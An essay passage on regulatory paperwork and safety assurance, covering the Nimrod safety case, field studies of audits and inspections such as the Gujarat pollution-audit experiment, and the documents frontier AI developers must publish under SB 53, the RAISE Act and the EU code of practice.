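Suppose the chance of a flaw before review, h, is 10 per cent, and the chance that a reviewer approves a sound aircraft, b, is 95 per cent. If a careful reviewer who would miss the flaw only one time in ten approves the aircraft, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 1 per cent. If a second reviewer would approve a flawed aircraft as often as a sound one, a equals b and the chance remains 10 per cent after approval. The danger is that people will mistake the second reviewer for the first and act as though the risk were about a ninth of what it is.

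QinetiQ's approval was close to the second kind, because its staff had not read the reports and so could not have based it on their contents. The MOD team's acceptance of BAE Systems' work was little better.

BAE Systems had identified the duct as a fire hazard in its analysis, and the word "open" correctly meant that nobody had yet worked out how serious the hazard was. That warning was lost when the customer accepted the reports, and the people who signed them learned less than they would have from a list of the open hazards.

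### Expensive, but mainly empty

The Nimrod safety case was slow and costly, but its main failure was box-ticking rather than procedural inflation, because it changed nothing about the duct. The £400,000 it cost was not too much to spend on the problem. At £2 million a life, the deaths of 14 people represent a loss of £28 million, without counting the aircraft, so a safety case at that price would have been worth buying if it had even a 1 in 70 chance of preventing such an accident.

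The distinction affects the remedy, because the MOD team could still have rated H73 "tolerable" if BAE Systems had written half or twice as many pages. Addressing the hazard required an engineer to examine the bay and a manager willing to pay for changes.

The Nimrods kept flying while their safety case was being prepared, so delay also left their crews exposed to the hazard for longer. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, delay mainly costs the operator money.

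The MOD then paid consultants over £3 million for a second Nimrod safety case, more than seven times the cost of the first, according to Human Factors 101. Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD seek repayment from BAE Systems for both safety cases.

### Twelve faults and a rejected name

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in many other military safety cases, and listed twelve. They fall into four groups.

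| Problem | Faults that Haddon-Cave listed |
|---|---|
| Too much paper | Excessive length; obscure language; cost out of proportion to the risk |
| The wrong authors | Routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft; too little input from the people who operated and maintained it |
| The wrong question | Arguing that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe; writing only to comply; digging out decades-old design papers; ignoring the effects of age; treating trivial hazards like catastrophic ones |
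| No real check or use | Audits of the process instead of the substance; documents that stayed on the shelf |

Clients that judge a safety case by its length tend to get a long document with little in it. Consultants wrote long safety cases partly to justify their invoices and partly for what Haddon-Cave called the "thud factor", the impression a heavy document makes. Some called their own output "bumpf". In some cases, secretaries at consulting firms had prepared the safety case because it followed the same format every time.

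Lord Cullen had reported much the same problems in 2001, after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told his inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave proposed that safety cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", which he shortened to SHAPED. The armed forces and their regulator, rather than contractors, would write them, with a major role for front-line staff. Each type of aircraft would have one risk register and one concise safety case, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life. Most of the six principles are meant to prevent excess, but the most important for the Nimrod was probably "home-grown", because the engineers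 at Kinloss worked on the aircraft every day and the people who wrote its safety case did not.

He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind authors that they were managing risks. The old name suggests that their job is to show that something is safe. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December, reports that the MOD accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The MOD rejected the new name on the grounds that people across defence and civilian industry already understood "safety case" and a change would cause confusion, but it adopted his definition for military aviation.

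In 2010 the MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), a regulator independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft. Two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reported that front-line staff were increasingly involved in safety cases. The officers responsible for aircraft found the new regulations clearer and more concise, although the first batch had created a "bow wave" of work for them. Manufacturers would still supply the initial safety case for a new design.

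The auditors judged the recommendation on concise risk cases "completed" because the requirement was now in the regulations. They did not examine in detail whether the safety cases had become shorter. Haddon-Cave had criticised audits for this same habit of checking the process rather than the product.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also drew on the Nimrod Review. Its inspectors' guide to safety cases has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case. Fingleton's 2025 findings suggest that such warnings do little to prevent long, outsourced safety cases while the reasons for writing them remain.

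### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and blamed the way people used them, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees a problem in the method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) compares how certifiers decide that a system's risk is acceptable and what evidence they ask for. Leveson's best-known objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this first among the problems she identifies and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's.

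The Nimrod shows how the wording of a task can affect what an engineer looks for. For an engineer asked to show that the hot duct is safe, the obvious evidence is 30 years of flights, but one asked how the duct could start a fire has to find out where fuel might collect, which leads to the bottom of the bay.

Leveson has also suggested that a regulator who reads an argument for safety may adopt its author's way of thinking instead of challenging it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe, and cites the Nimrod as an example.

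Some safety engineers think the charge of bias against safety cases is unfair. In a discussion headed *NYTimes* on a specialist mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft would not have the same bias, since they too review evidence that the manufacturer has chosen. A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached safety cases.

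These replies rest on personal experience, and people are poor at noticing their own biases. Ladkin's question also leaves open the possibility that both systems are biased. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. If so, the practical question is how well a safety case can help other people see its writers' bias.

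In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that engineers always write safety cases at the end of a project, when it is too late to change the design, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

One bad safety case does not condemn the method. BAE Systems had already listed H73, so competent people following the same procedure could well have fixed it. But if ordinary pressures of money and time regularly turn safety cases into formalities, blaming misuse is not enough, because a regulator has to choose a method for the organisations it actually regulates.

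### Building doubt into the argument

Several changes might make a safety case more likely to reveal bad news. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, told Haddon-Cave that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should say where more work is needed. Under that rule, the Nimrod safety case would have had to include a plain statement that 40 per cent of its hazards were still open.

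Safety case writers can also record the strongest objection to each claim. If the claim is that fuel cannot reach the hot duct, a reviewer might object that a tank could overflow during refuelling and the fuel could run down into the bay. The writers would then have to answer with evidence, such as a test with coloured water, or leave the objection in the document for the person who signs it to see. This is useful only if the writers cannot delete objections they dislike and somebody has the authority to ground the aircraft when one goes unanswered.

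Kelly argues that a safety case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to attack it, and that the second is too often missing. He also warns against claims that only approximate the truth. For example, a diagram may include the claim that engineers have dealt acceptably with all the hazards, when the position in the log it cites is much less clear. This is easier to miss in a complicated diagram. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long, and warned that their complexity gives false comfort.

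The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but its independence did not help because nobody made sure that it read the reports. A customer could ask the reviewer to list the documents it has read and the hazards it considers unresolved, then discuss a few of those hazards with it in detail. This would add little paperwork and make it much harder for the reviewer to sign off without having read the reports.

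Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in each claim of a safety case and combine the results into an overall figure. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of a technique usually offer an example in which the calculation produces a plausible answer, but seldom test the technique by experiment or against past cases. A precise figure could make matters worse if it persuades people to trust an argument they have not read.

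### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases reduce accidents, or that they do not. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. Proponents have claimed many benefits for safety cases, while much of the doubt about their cost is anecdotal.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that researchers knew little even about what safety experts thought of the benefits and difficulties of assurance cases. Meanwhile, the method has spread through international standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* describes safety cases as accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries. Wide acceptance does not show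 that they reduce risk, since the Nimrod's operators also widely believed, wrongly, that their aircraft was safe.

The best-known cases are also a biased sample. After an accident, an inquiry examines the safety case and finds its faults. When an operator notices a missing shutdown valve while writing a safety case and fits one, as happened in the North Sea, there is no explosion and usually no inquiry. Counting notorious failures therefore makes safety cases look worse than they are. Operators' success stories have the opposite bias, because operators rarely publicise safety cases from which they learned nothing.

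A controlled experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers could give several teams the same number of hours and the same design, with known faults hidden in it. Some teams would write a safety case, while others would search directly for ways the system could fail. Researchers would compare how many faults each group found and how confident each was that it had found them all. If the teams writing safety cases found fewer faults but felt more confident, that would support Leveson. The experiment would still test the method under favorable conditions, because it would leave out the budget and career pressures that shaped the Nimrod safety case.

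## What field studies show about audits, inspections and required planning

Researchers have tested audits and inspections in working factories, where managers face budgets and penalties. The most informative experiment was in Gujarat, India, where the regulator, auditors and factories all agreed that the existing audits were unreliable.

### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the Gujarat High Court responded by making third-party audits compulsory for polluting industries. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who had to measure its pollution every year and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

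As safeguards, the court required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile mill, and some auditors would supply a report for $200. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Manufacturers asked the court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board had never done anything with the reports. According to Pande (2016), the court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to act on the reports instead of archiving them.

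*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked 240 at random to keep choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random in 2009 and 2010 and paid them from a central fund, at a flat $900 per plant in the first year. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers based pay on accuracy, from $700 per plant for the least accurate auditors to $1,050 for those whose readings came closest to the colleges'.

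Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. The auditors had apparently invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. They also overstated pollution at some much cleaner plants, since proving that a plant is very clean costs more than writing down a figure that just passes.

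Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new arrangements cut that rate by 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent. The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors, because firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year.

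Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor who invents readings would receive the higher fee too. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and taking proper samples costs about $520. If a college rechecks one report in five and always recognises an invented one, inventing readings is profitable unless getting caught costs the auditor more than $520 / 0.2 = $2,600, or about three audit fees. Losing future work could easily cost an auditor that much. Rechecks alone might not be enough either, because plants that choose their own auditors will still favour lenient ones.

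Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they introduced it for all the assigned auditors at once, without a randomized comparison.

### Who cleaned up, and why

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

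For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was about 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would therefore be about 61 milligrams per litre. These plants averaged 191, so the typical plant would still have been at about 130, far over the legal limit of 30. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

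Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10 per cent of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70 per cent when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

Honest reporting changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on it. Suppose closure would cost a plant $100,000, cleaning up would cost $30,000, and better audits raise the chance of a truthful report from 30 to 90 per cent. If a plant is slightly over the limit and has a 10 per cent chance of closure after a truthful report, its expected penalty rises from $3,000 to $9,000. That is still less than the cost of cleaning up, so it keeps polluting. If a plant is far over the limit and has a 70 per cent chance of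 closure, its expected penalty rises from $21,000 to $63,000, so it cleans up.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Several plants that chose their own auditors had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11, though they had good evidence that the extreme readings were genuine. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that several of them belong to, reports a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, but the experiment found clear evidence only for water. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

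Gujarat's auditors measured a physical quantity that someone else could measure again a few days later. An auditor's judgment of a company's safety culture, or of its plan for a rare explosion, is much harder to check this way.

### The reform that Gujarat kept

The board approved the new system in 2012 and introduced it statewide in 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie found that by 2019 the board had not introduced on-site rechecks, and its officials were reviewing the reports themselves. A former official said the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions. 3ie thought that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the lack of rechecks.

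An official reading a report cannot tell whether the auditor got a plausible number from a laboratory or made it up. The statewide system could therefore be much weaker than the one in the experiment. The experiment gives no estimate of how well random assignment works without rechecks. Even the full package might weaken over time, because the colleges could eventually start colluding with auditors, and the researchers followed it for only two years.

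Officials in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied Gujarat's system but changed nothing, and in 2019 plants there still certified their own compliance. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that later national rules provide for certified auditors and random assignment, and supplement regulators' existing checks. The news agency ANI reported in June 2026 that the government had made third-party environmental audits compulsory for industries (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*).

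### Why auditors find so much missing paperwork

Most audits of safety and quality cover management as well as measurements, and their findings are mainly about documents. Nair, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing a quality improvement initiative for private healthcare facilities to achieve accreditation*, studied 28 private hospitals and clinics in India that wanted a basic certificate from the national accreditation board. Insurers require the certificate for some services, and a government health scheme pays accredited hospitals more. The board's assessors found 831 failures to meet its standards. Of these, 579 (70 per cent) concerned documentation, 19 per cent concerned training, and less than 8 per cent were shortages of staff, supplies and equipment.

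The apparent emphasis on paperwork in these figures partly reflects the order in which assessors worked. For each requirement, an assessor first looked for a suitable written policy. If it was missing or incomplete, the assessor gave a score of zero without checking what staff did. The assessor interviewed staff, looked for equipment and read patients' records only if the policy was adequate.

Suppose a hospital has to meet 100 requirements. It lacks a proper policy for 20 of them, and staff also do the work badly for 10 of those 20. Staff do the work badly for 8 of the other 80. The assessor will record the 20 as failures of documentation and only the 8 as failures of practice, so documentation will account for 71 per cent of recorded failures. The hospital actually has 18 failures of practice, almost as many as its failures of documentation.

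Some missing documents also matter a great deal to patients. The most common failures included missing records of consent to surgery or anaesthesia, and medication orders that were incomplete or hard to read. A nurse who misreads an order may give the wrong dose. But the assessors checked whether medication orders were complete, not whether they were correct, so a complete and legible order for the wrong drug could pass.

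Counts from construction sites are similar. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* (Kjellén, 2023) tested a checklist on two Norwegian tunnel projects, each with about 50 workers at its peak. The checklist covered seven hazards, such as moving machines and falls from roofs, that accounted for 78 per cent of Norwegian construction deaths from 2011 to 2016. A safety adviser employed by the client made 144 relevant checks across 12 activities and found 44 faults, 40 of which were inadequate documentation. The other four included a missing fall-arrest system and workers ignoring the danger zone around a machine.

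The checklist made this result likely because it covered risk assessments, instructions, training, machine certificates and maintenance, which auditors often have to check through records. Watching a digger for ten minutes, for example, doesn't show whether its driver has been trained. A missing maintenance record might mean that a mechanic forgot to file a form or that nobody had checked the brakes.

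Kjellén compared the adviser's audit findings with investigations of five fatal construction accidents. In one, the brakes had failed before and nobody had repaired them. In another, the operator had no licence or training for the machine. Documents on maintenance and training might have revealed both dangers. But three of the five accidents involved improvised work, and the adviser had audited only activities listed in the project's plan. The investigators also examined the machines more closely than the adviser, who relied mainly on documents and interviews.

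Five accidents are too few to show how often a missing document means there is a real danger. A better test would be to examine the machine or watch the worker whenever a record is missing. If the brakes were sound in 39 of 40 cases, the auditors would be wasting most of their time, but if they were faulty in ten, the missing records would be a valuable warning.

Who carried out the audits also mattered in Norway. At the first site, the main contractor and the client audited in parallel with the same checklist, but the contractor's results were too unreliable to publish. Kjellén says the contractor's managers were not motivated to put resources into extra checks outside their contract. The contractor also tended not to ask subcontractors for proof of training or safe equipment, because it had already approved them for the work. Even the client's audits sometimes came too late, because specialist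 crews could finish a short job before anyone corrected the faults.

### Corrective actions and scores

An audit reduces risk only if someone then fixes a real problem. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae found that the corrective actions that followed safety audits dealt mostly with paperwork and rarely with physical hazards. Bateman, writing for the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarizes the research as finding that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede disasters, and so served more as reassurance.

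Norwegian shipping companies commonly closed audit cases by adding a procedure. Similarly, a company whose crane has no inspection record can introduce a new form instead of inspecting the crane. However, a list of corrective actions may leave out some physical repairs, such as replacing a missing guard rail the same afternoon an auditor points it out.

In *Twice as likely to die*, Wassenaar (2024) cites this research and other studies to argue that generic audit criteria can lead to corrective actions that miss the real problem. Wassenaar suggests that auditors should watch people work and talk to groups of workers, then compare what they learn with the written procedures. The title refers to New Zealand's rate of deaths at work, which was twice Australia's between 2016 and 2022. That gap is poor evidence against audits, because New Zealand modelled its safety law on Australia's, and the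 two countries may differ in how they count deaths and in the kinds of work people do.

Scoring audits can make matters worse, as it did in the South Australian organisations that pursued the score instead of safety. If an updated training register and a quieter machine earn the same points, a manager who needs a higher score will update the register. Blewett and O'Keeffe also found that audits failed because workers took no part, people were confused about the criteria, and some auditors lacked skill or independence. They concluded that safety auditing had become a ritual.

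The Indian hospitals show how a score can rise faster than the things it is meant to measure. The average hospital's score rose from 9 to 80 per cent, with every requirement worth up to ten points. None of the 28 hospitals had a documented organisation chart before receiving help, and 27 had one by the time of the official assessment. Clear, signed and dated medication orders improved least, as the number of hospitals meeting that standard stayed at 10.

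Some of that rise reflected practical improvements. The number of hospitals with accessible hand-washing facilities in all patient areas increased from 9 to 21. But Nair and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure patients' health. They worked for the organisation that prepared the hospitals, and its staff had also carried out the first assessment. None of the hospitals passed the official assessment at the first attempt. They earned their certificates later by reporting their changes to the board.

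Audit reports may also leave out some of what auditors learn. Gelderen (2017) found that hospital boards considered internal audits useful for spotting risks to patients and for changing policy. Auditors could detect an unsafe culture or poor communication between colleagues through interviews and site visits, but these "soft signals" did not appear in their reports. A board that wants to hear about them probably needs to talk to the auditors as well as read their reports. The study's findings reflect board members' opinions, and people who commission audits may tend to view them favorably.

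### Inspections that reduced injuries

The best evidence that checking workplaces can prevent injuries comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury claims fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of the claims fell by 26 per cent. The effect lasted at least four years after the inspection. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

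Costs fell by more than the number of claims, so the reduction probably included serious injuries. These are hard to hide, which is evidence against the explanation that inspected firms only became better at discouraging claims.

The state employed the inspectors, so firms could not choose a lenient one. Inspectors examined machines and working conditions as well as records, and could fine an employer or order it to correct a hazard. The study cannot separate the effect of examining machines from that of reading the firm's written safety programme. But it shows that a visit from an independent inspector with legal powers can make workplaces safer, and that the benefit can last long after the visit.

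More inspections do not always help. While testing audits in Gujarat, the same researchers also doubled the number of inspections at some randomly chosen plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The board's inspectors had already been concentrating on the plants they suspected of polluting most, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters. The researchers estimated that an inspection of a plant the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random inspection.

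The two results are compatible because the California study compared inspection with no inspection, while the Gujarat study added visits to a system that already inspected most plants. Inspectors in California could also penalise employers for ordinary hazards, but plants in Gujarat that were slightly over the limit were unlikely to be penalised. Random selection helps researchers measure what inspections achieve, but a regulator that knows which sites are most dangerous can usually do more good by inspecting those.

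### Planning that firms had to do

The strongest study of required planning concerns toxic chemicals. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to write pollution prevention plans. A plant had to work out how it used toxic chemicals and look for ways to use less, but it generally did not have to carry out the plan.

Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) followed about 31,000 plants in states with and without laws requiring plants to plan how to reduce pollution. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than the others. They were also more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution. The difference lasted for up to six years after a state introduced its law, then disappeared.

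The most likely explanation is that managers found savings they had never looked for. A plant that replaces a toxic solvent may spend less on solvent and waste disposal. As in Coglianese and Lazer's model, the firm has to be pushed to look for savings but will act on them without further pressure.

This would also explain why the effect faded. Suppose a planning review costs $100,000 and each improvement it uncovers is worth $60,000. The first review uncovers five improvements, worth $300,000. A second review of the same processes three years later uncovers only one, so it costs $40,000 more than it saves. A planning rule that was worthwhile at first can become procedural inflation if it requires the same search every few years, although a new review may be worthwhile again when the plant changes its process.

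The evidence has two weaknesses. The states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger environmental movements. Plants also reported their own releases to the federal government, and a plant under more scrutiny might have reported differently. Even so, a change this large across so many plants is hard to explain if required planning only produces paperwork.

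The plants paid for their own planning, and nobody rechecked their plans the way Gujarat's colleges rechecked readings. Independent checking probably mattered less here because a plant trying to save money on solvents gains nothing from an inaccurate plan. This reasoning does not apply to hazards that are expensive to fix and mainly threaten other people.

### Certificates and promises

Many companies voluntarily adopt safety systems and have an outside body certify them. OHSAS 18001, an international standard since replaced by ISO 45001, required a company to identify hazards, set objectives, train staff and review its own performance. Certifiers examined the system and visited the site, but a company did not need a low injury rate to pass. Each company chose and paid its certifier, as Gujarat's plants had done with their auditors.

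In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel compared certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought the certificate were already safer than average, so it could help a customer identify a safe supplier even if certification did not itself improve safety. After certification, injuries and illnesses at these workplaces fell by about 20 per cent relative to the comparison group.

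A company that volunteers for certification may have decided to improve safety anyway, perhaps after appointing a new manager, and matching it with a similar uncertified company cannot fully remove this difference. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues found in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (2019) that certified Spanish companies did not have better accident records than uncertified ones. The standard may work well for companies that want to use it but do little for those that only need the certificate to win contracts.

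The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had even weaker checks. The industry adopted it in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to accept principles and codes of practice, and judged their own progress. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied emissions up to 1996, a period in which the association neither required outside verification nor punished members that fell short. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. They suggest that dirtier companies joined to improve their reputations, knowing that nobody would expel them.

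Two later studies, both covering 1988 to 2001, complicate this verdict. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about 69 per cent.

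The programme may have had opposite effects because different people bear the losses. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and stop production for months, so even an unsupervised company has good reason to follow a useful code for preventing explosions. Routine emissions mostly harm neighbours. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the earlier comparison between firms that bear all their losses and firms that bear only 5 per cent.

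### When process rules worked

The studies differ in what the checkers examined, who paid and how long the effects lasted.

| Setting | What checkers examined | Who chose or paid them | Main result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Emissions, with a fifth of readings rechecked | Researchers, from a central fund | 80% fewer false readings; less water pollution | Still visible six months after a two-year trial |
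| Indian hospitals | Documents first, then practice and patient records | Accreditation board sent assessors; a donor funded the preparation | Scores rose from 9% to 80%; health not measured | No follow-up |
| Norwegian tunnels | Mainly documents, with some observation | Client | 44 faults found; injuries not measured | No follow-up |
| California inspections | Working conditions and records | State | 9.4% fewer injury claims | At least four years |
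| American pollution planning | Little outside checking; plants reported their own releases | Plants paid for their plans | Releases about 30% lower | Up to six years |
| OHSAS 18001 | Management system and site practice | Certified company | 20% fewer injuries in America; no better record in Spain | Varied with the study |
| Responsible Care | Companies assessed themselves | Companies | More pollution but fewer accidents | Studies ended in 1996 and 2001 |

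One way process rules seem to reduce harm is by giving regulators information that a firm would prefer to hide, as the reformed audits did in Gujarat. This requires an auditor who does not depend on the firm for work, a way to catch false reports, and a regulator willing to act on true ones. Gujarat met the first two conditions during the experiment, but the regulator was willing to act only against the worst polluters, and those were the plants that reduced their pollution. Legislators who now want outside audits of AI developers must also decide who appoints the auditors and who checks them.

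In following process rules, a firm can also learn something useful that it had not looked for, as apparently happened with pollution planning. Independent checkers matter less in that case, because the firm gains by acting on what it finds. But the benefit is likely to shrink as the firm uses up the easy improvements, and a regulator should then require a new plan when something changes instead of every year.

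Gujarat's auditors had submitted reports for more than a decade before anyone compared their readings with pollution measured at the chimneys and drains. Safety auditors could also recheck a random sample, which doesn't depend on having more documents. An auditor who reads the maintenance records for 20 construction machines could choose four at random and test their brakes. If five of the 20 had faulty brakes, the four tests would have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one, however complete the records looked.

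## What frontier AI developers write, and for whom

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), relies mostly on what developers write about themselves. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that legislators dropped earlier proposals to require outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

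### Duties to publish and duties to reduce risk

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

| Rules | In force | What a large developer must write | What it must do about the risk | Maximum penalty |
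|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A public safety framework, a report on each new model, risk assessments for the state, incident reports | Follow its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar documents, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Largely as in California | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | A safety and security framework, and a report on each model | Assess and mitigate "systemic" risks | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

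SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year, publish any material change within 30 days and briefly explain the reason for it, according to PolicyRisk. Late amendments softened the bill: they lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and simplified the report for developers earning less than $500 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

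New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A March 2026 amendment brought the act closer to California's law. It set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), whereas the December version had allowed up to $3 million for repeat violations (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). New York also gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as part of a wider departure from California's approach.

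Most of the American duties require developers to report or publish information. The duty that comes closest to requiring them to reduce risk is the duty to follow their own frameworks, because a developer that breaks its framework can be fined even if it published everything on time. But the developer decides what its framework promises, and California does not approve it in advance. A British oil company also writes its own rules in its safety case, but the regulator can reject them.

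Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise not to release a certain kind of model without a $50 million security upgrade. Breaking that promise could bring a $1 million fine, whereas a promise of "appropriate" security would be hard to break. The fine is too small to make the developer keep the expensive promise, but it gives the developer's lawyers a reason to advise against making it. Damage to the developer's reputation may matter more than the fine.

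European law, by contrast, requires developers to mitigate risk regardless of what their own documents promise. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as the framework that California requires and as a public summary of the one that the European code requires. The company already had a *Preparedness Framework*, which governs its own decisions. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the older one "the foundation" of its approach and said the new one applied relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations.

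Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework instead uses three numbered tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It also covers harmful manipulation of the public, but sets no tiers for it and calls the company's approach "exploratory".

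Some of this is useful because it translates the Preparedness Framework into the laws' terms. The laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and define catastrophe by deaths and the dollar value of damage, whereas the framework has its own definitions and no computing threshold. Without the new document, a regulator would have to work out which parts of the framework address which legal duty. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. For example, if it had accepted a model's hacking ability because only vetted experts could use the model, the record would show that a wider release needs a new decision.

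Staff must maintain two scales for many of the same hazards and update both when the evidence changes. A single document with a legal appendix might have avoided this modest amount of extra procedure.

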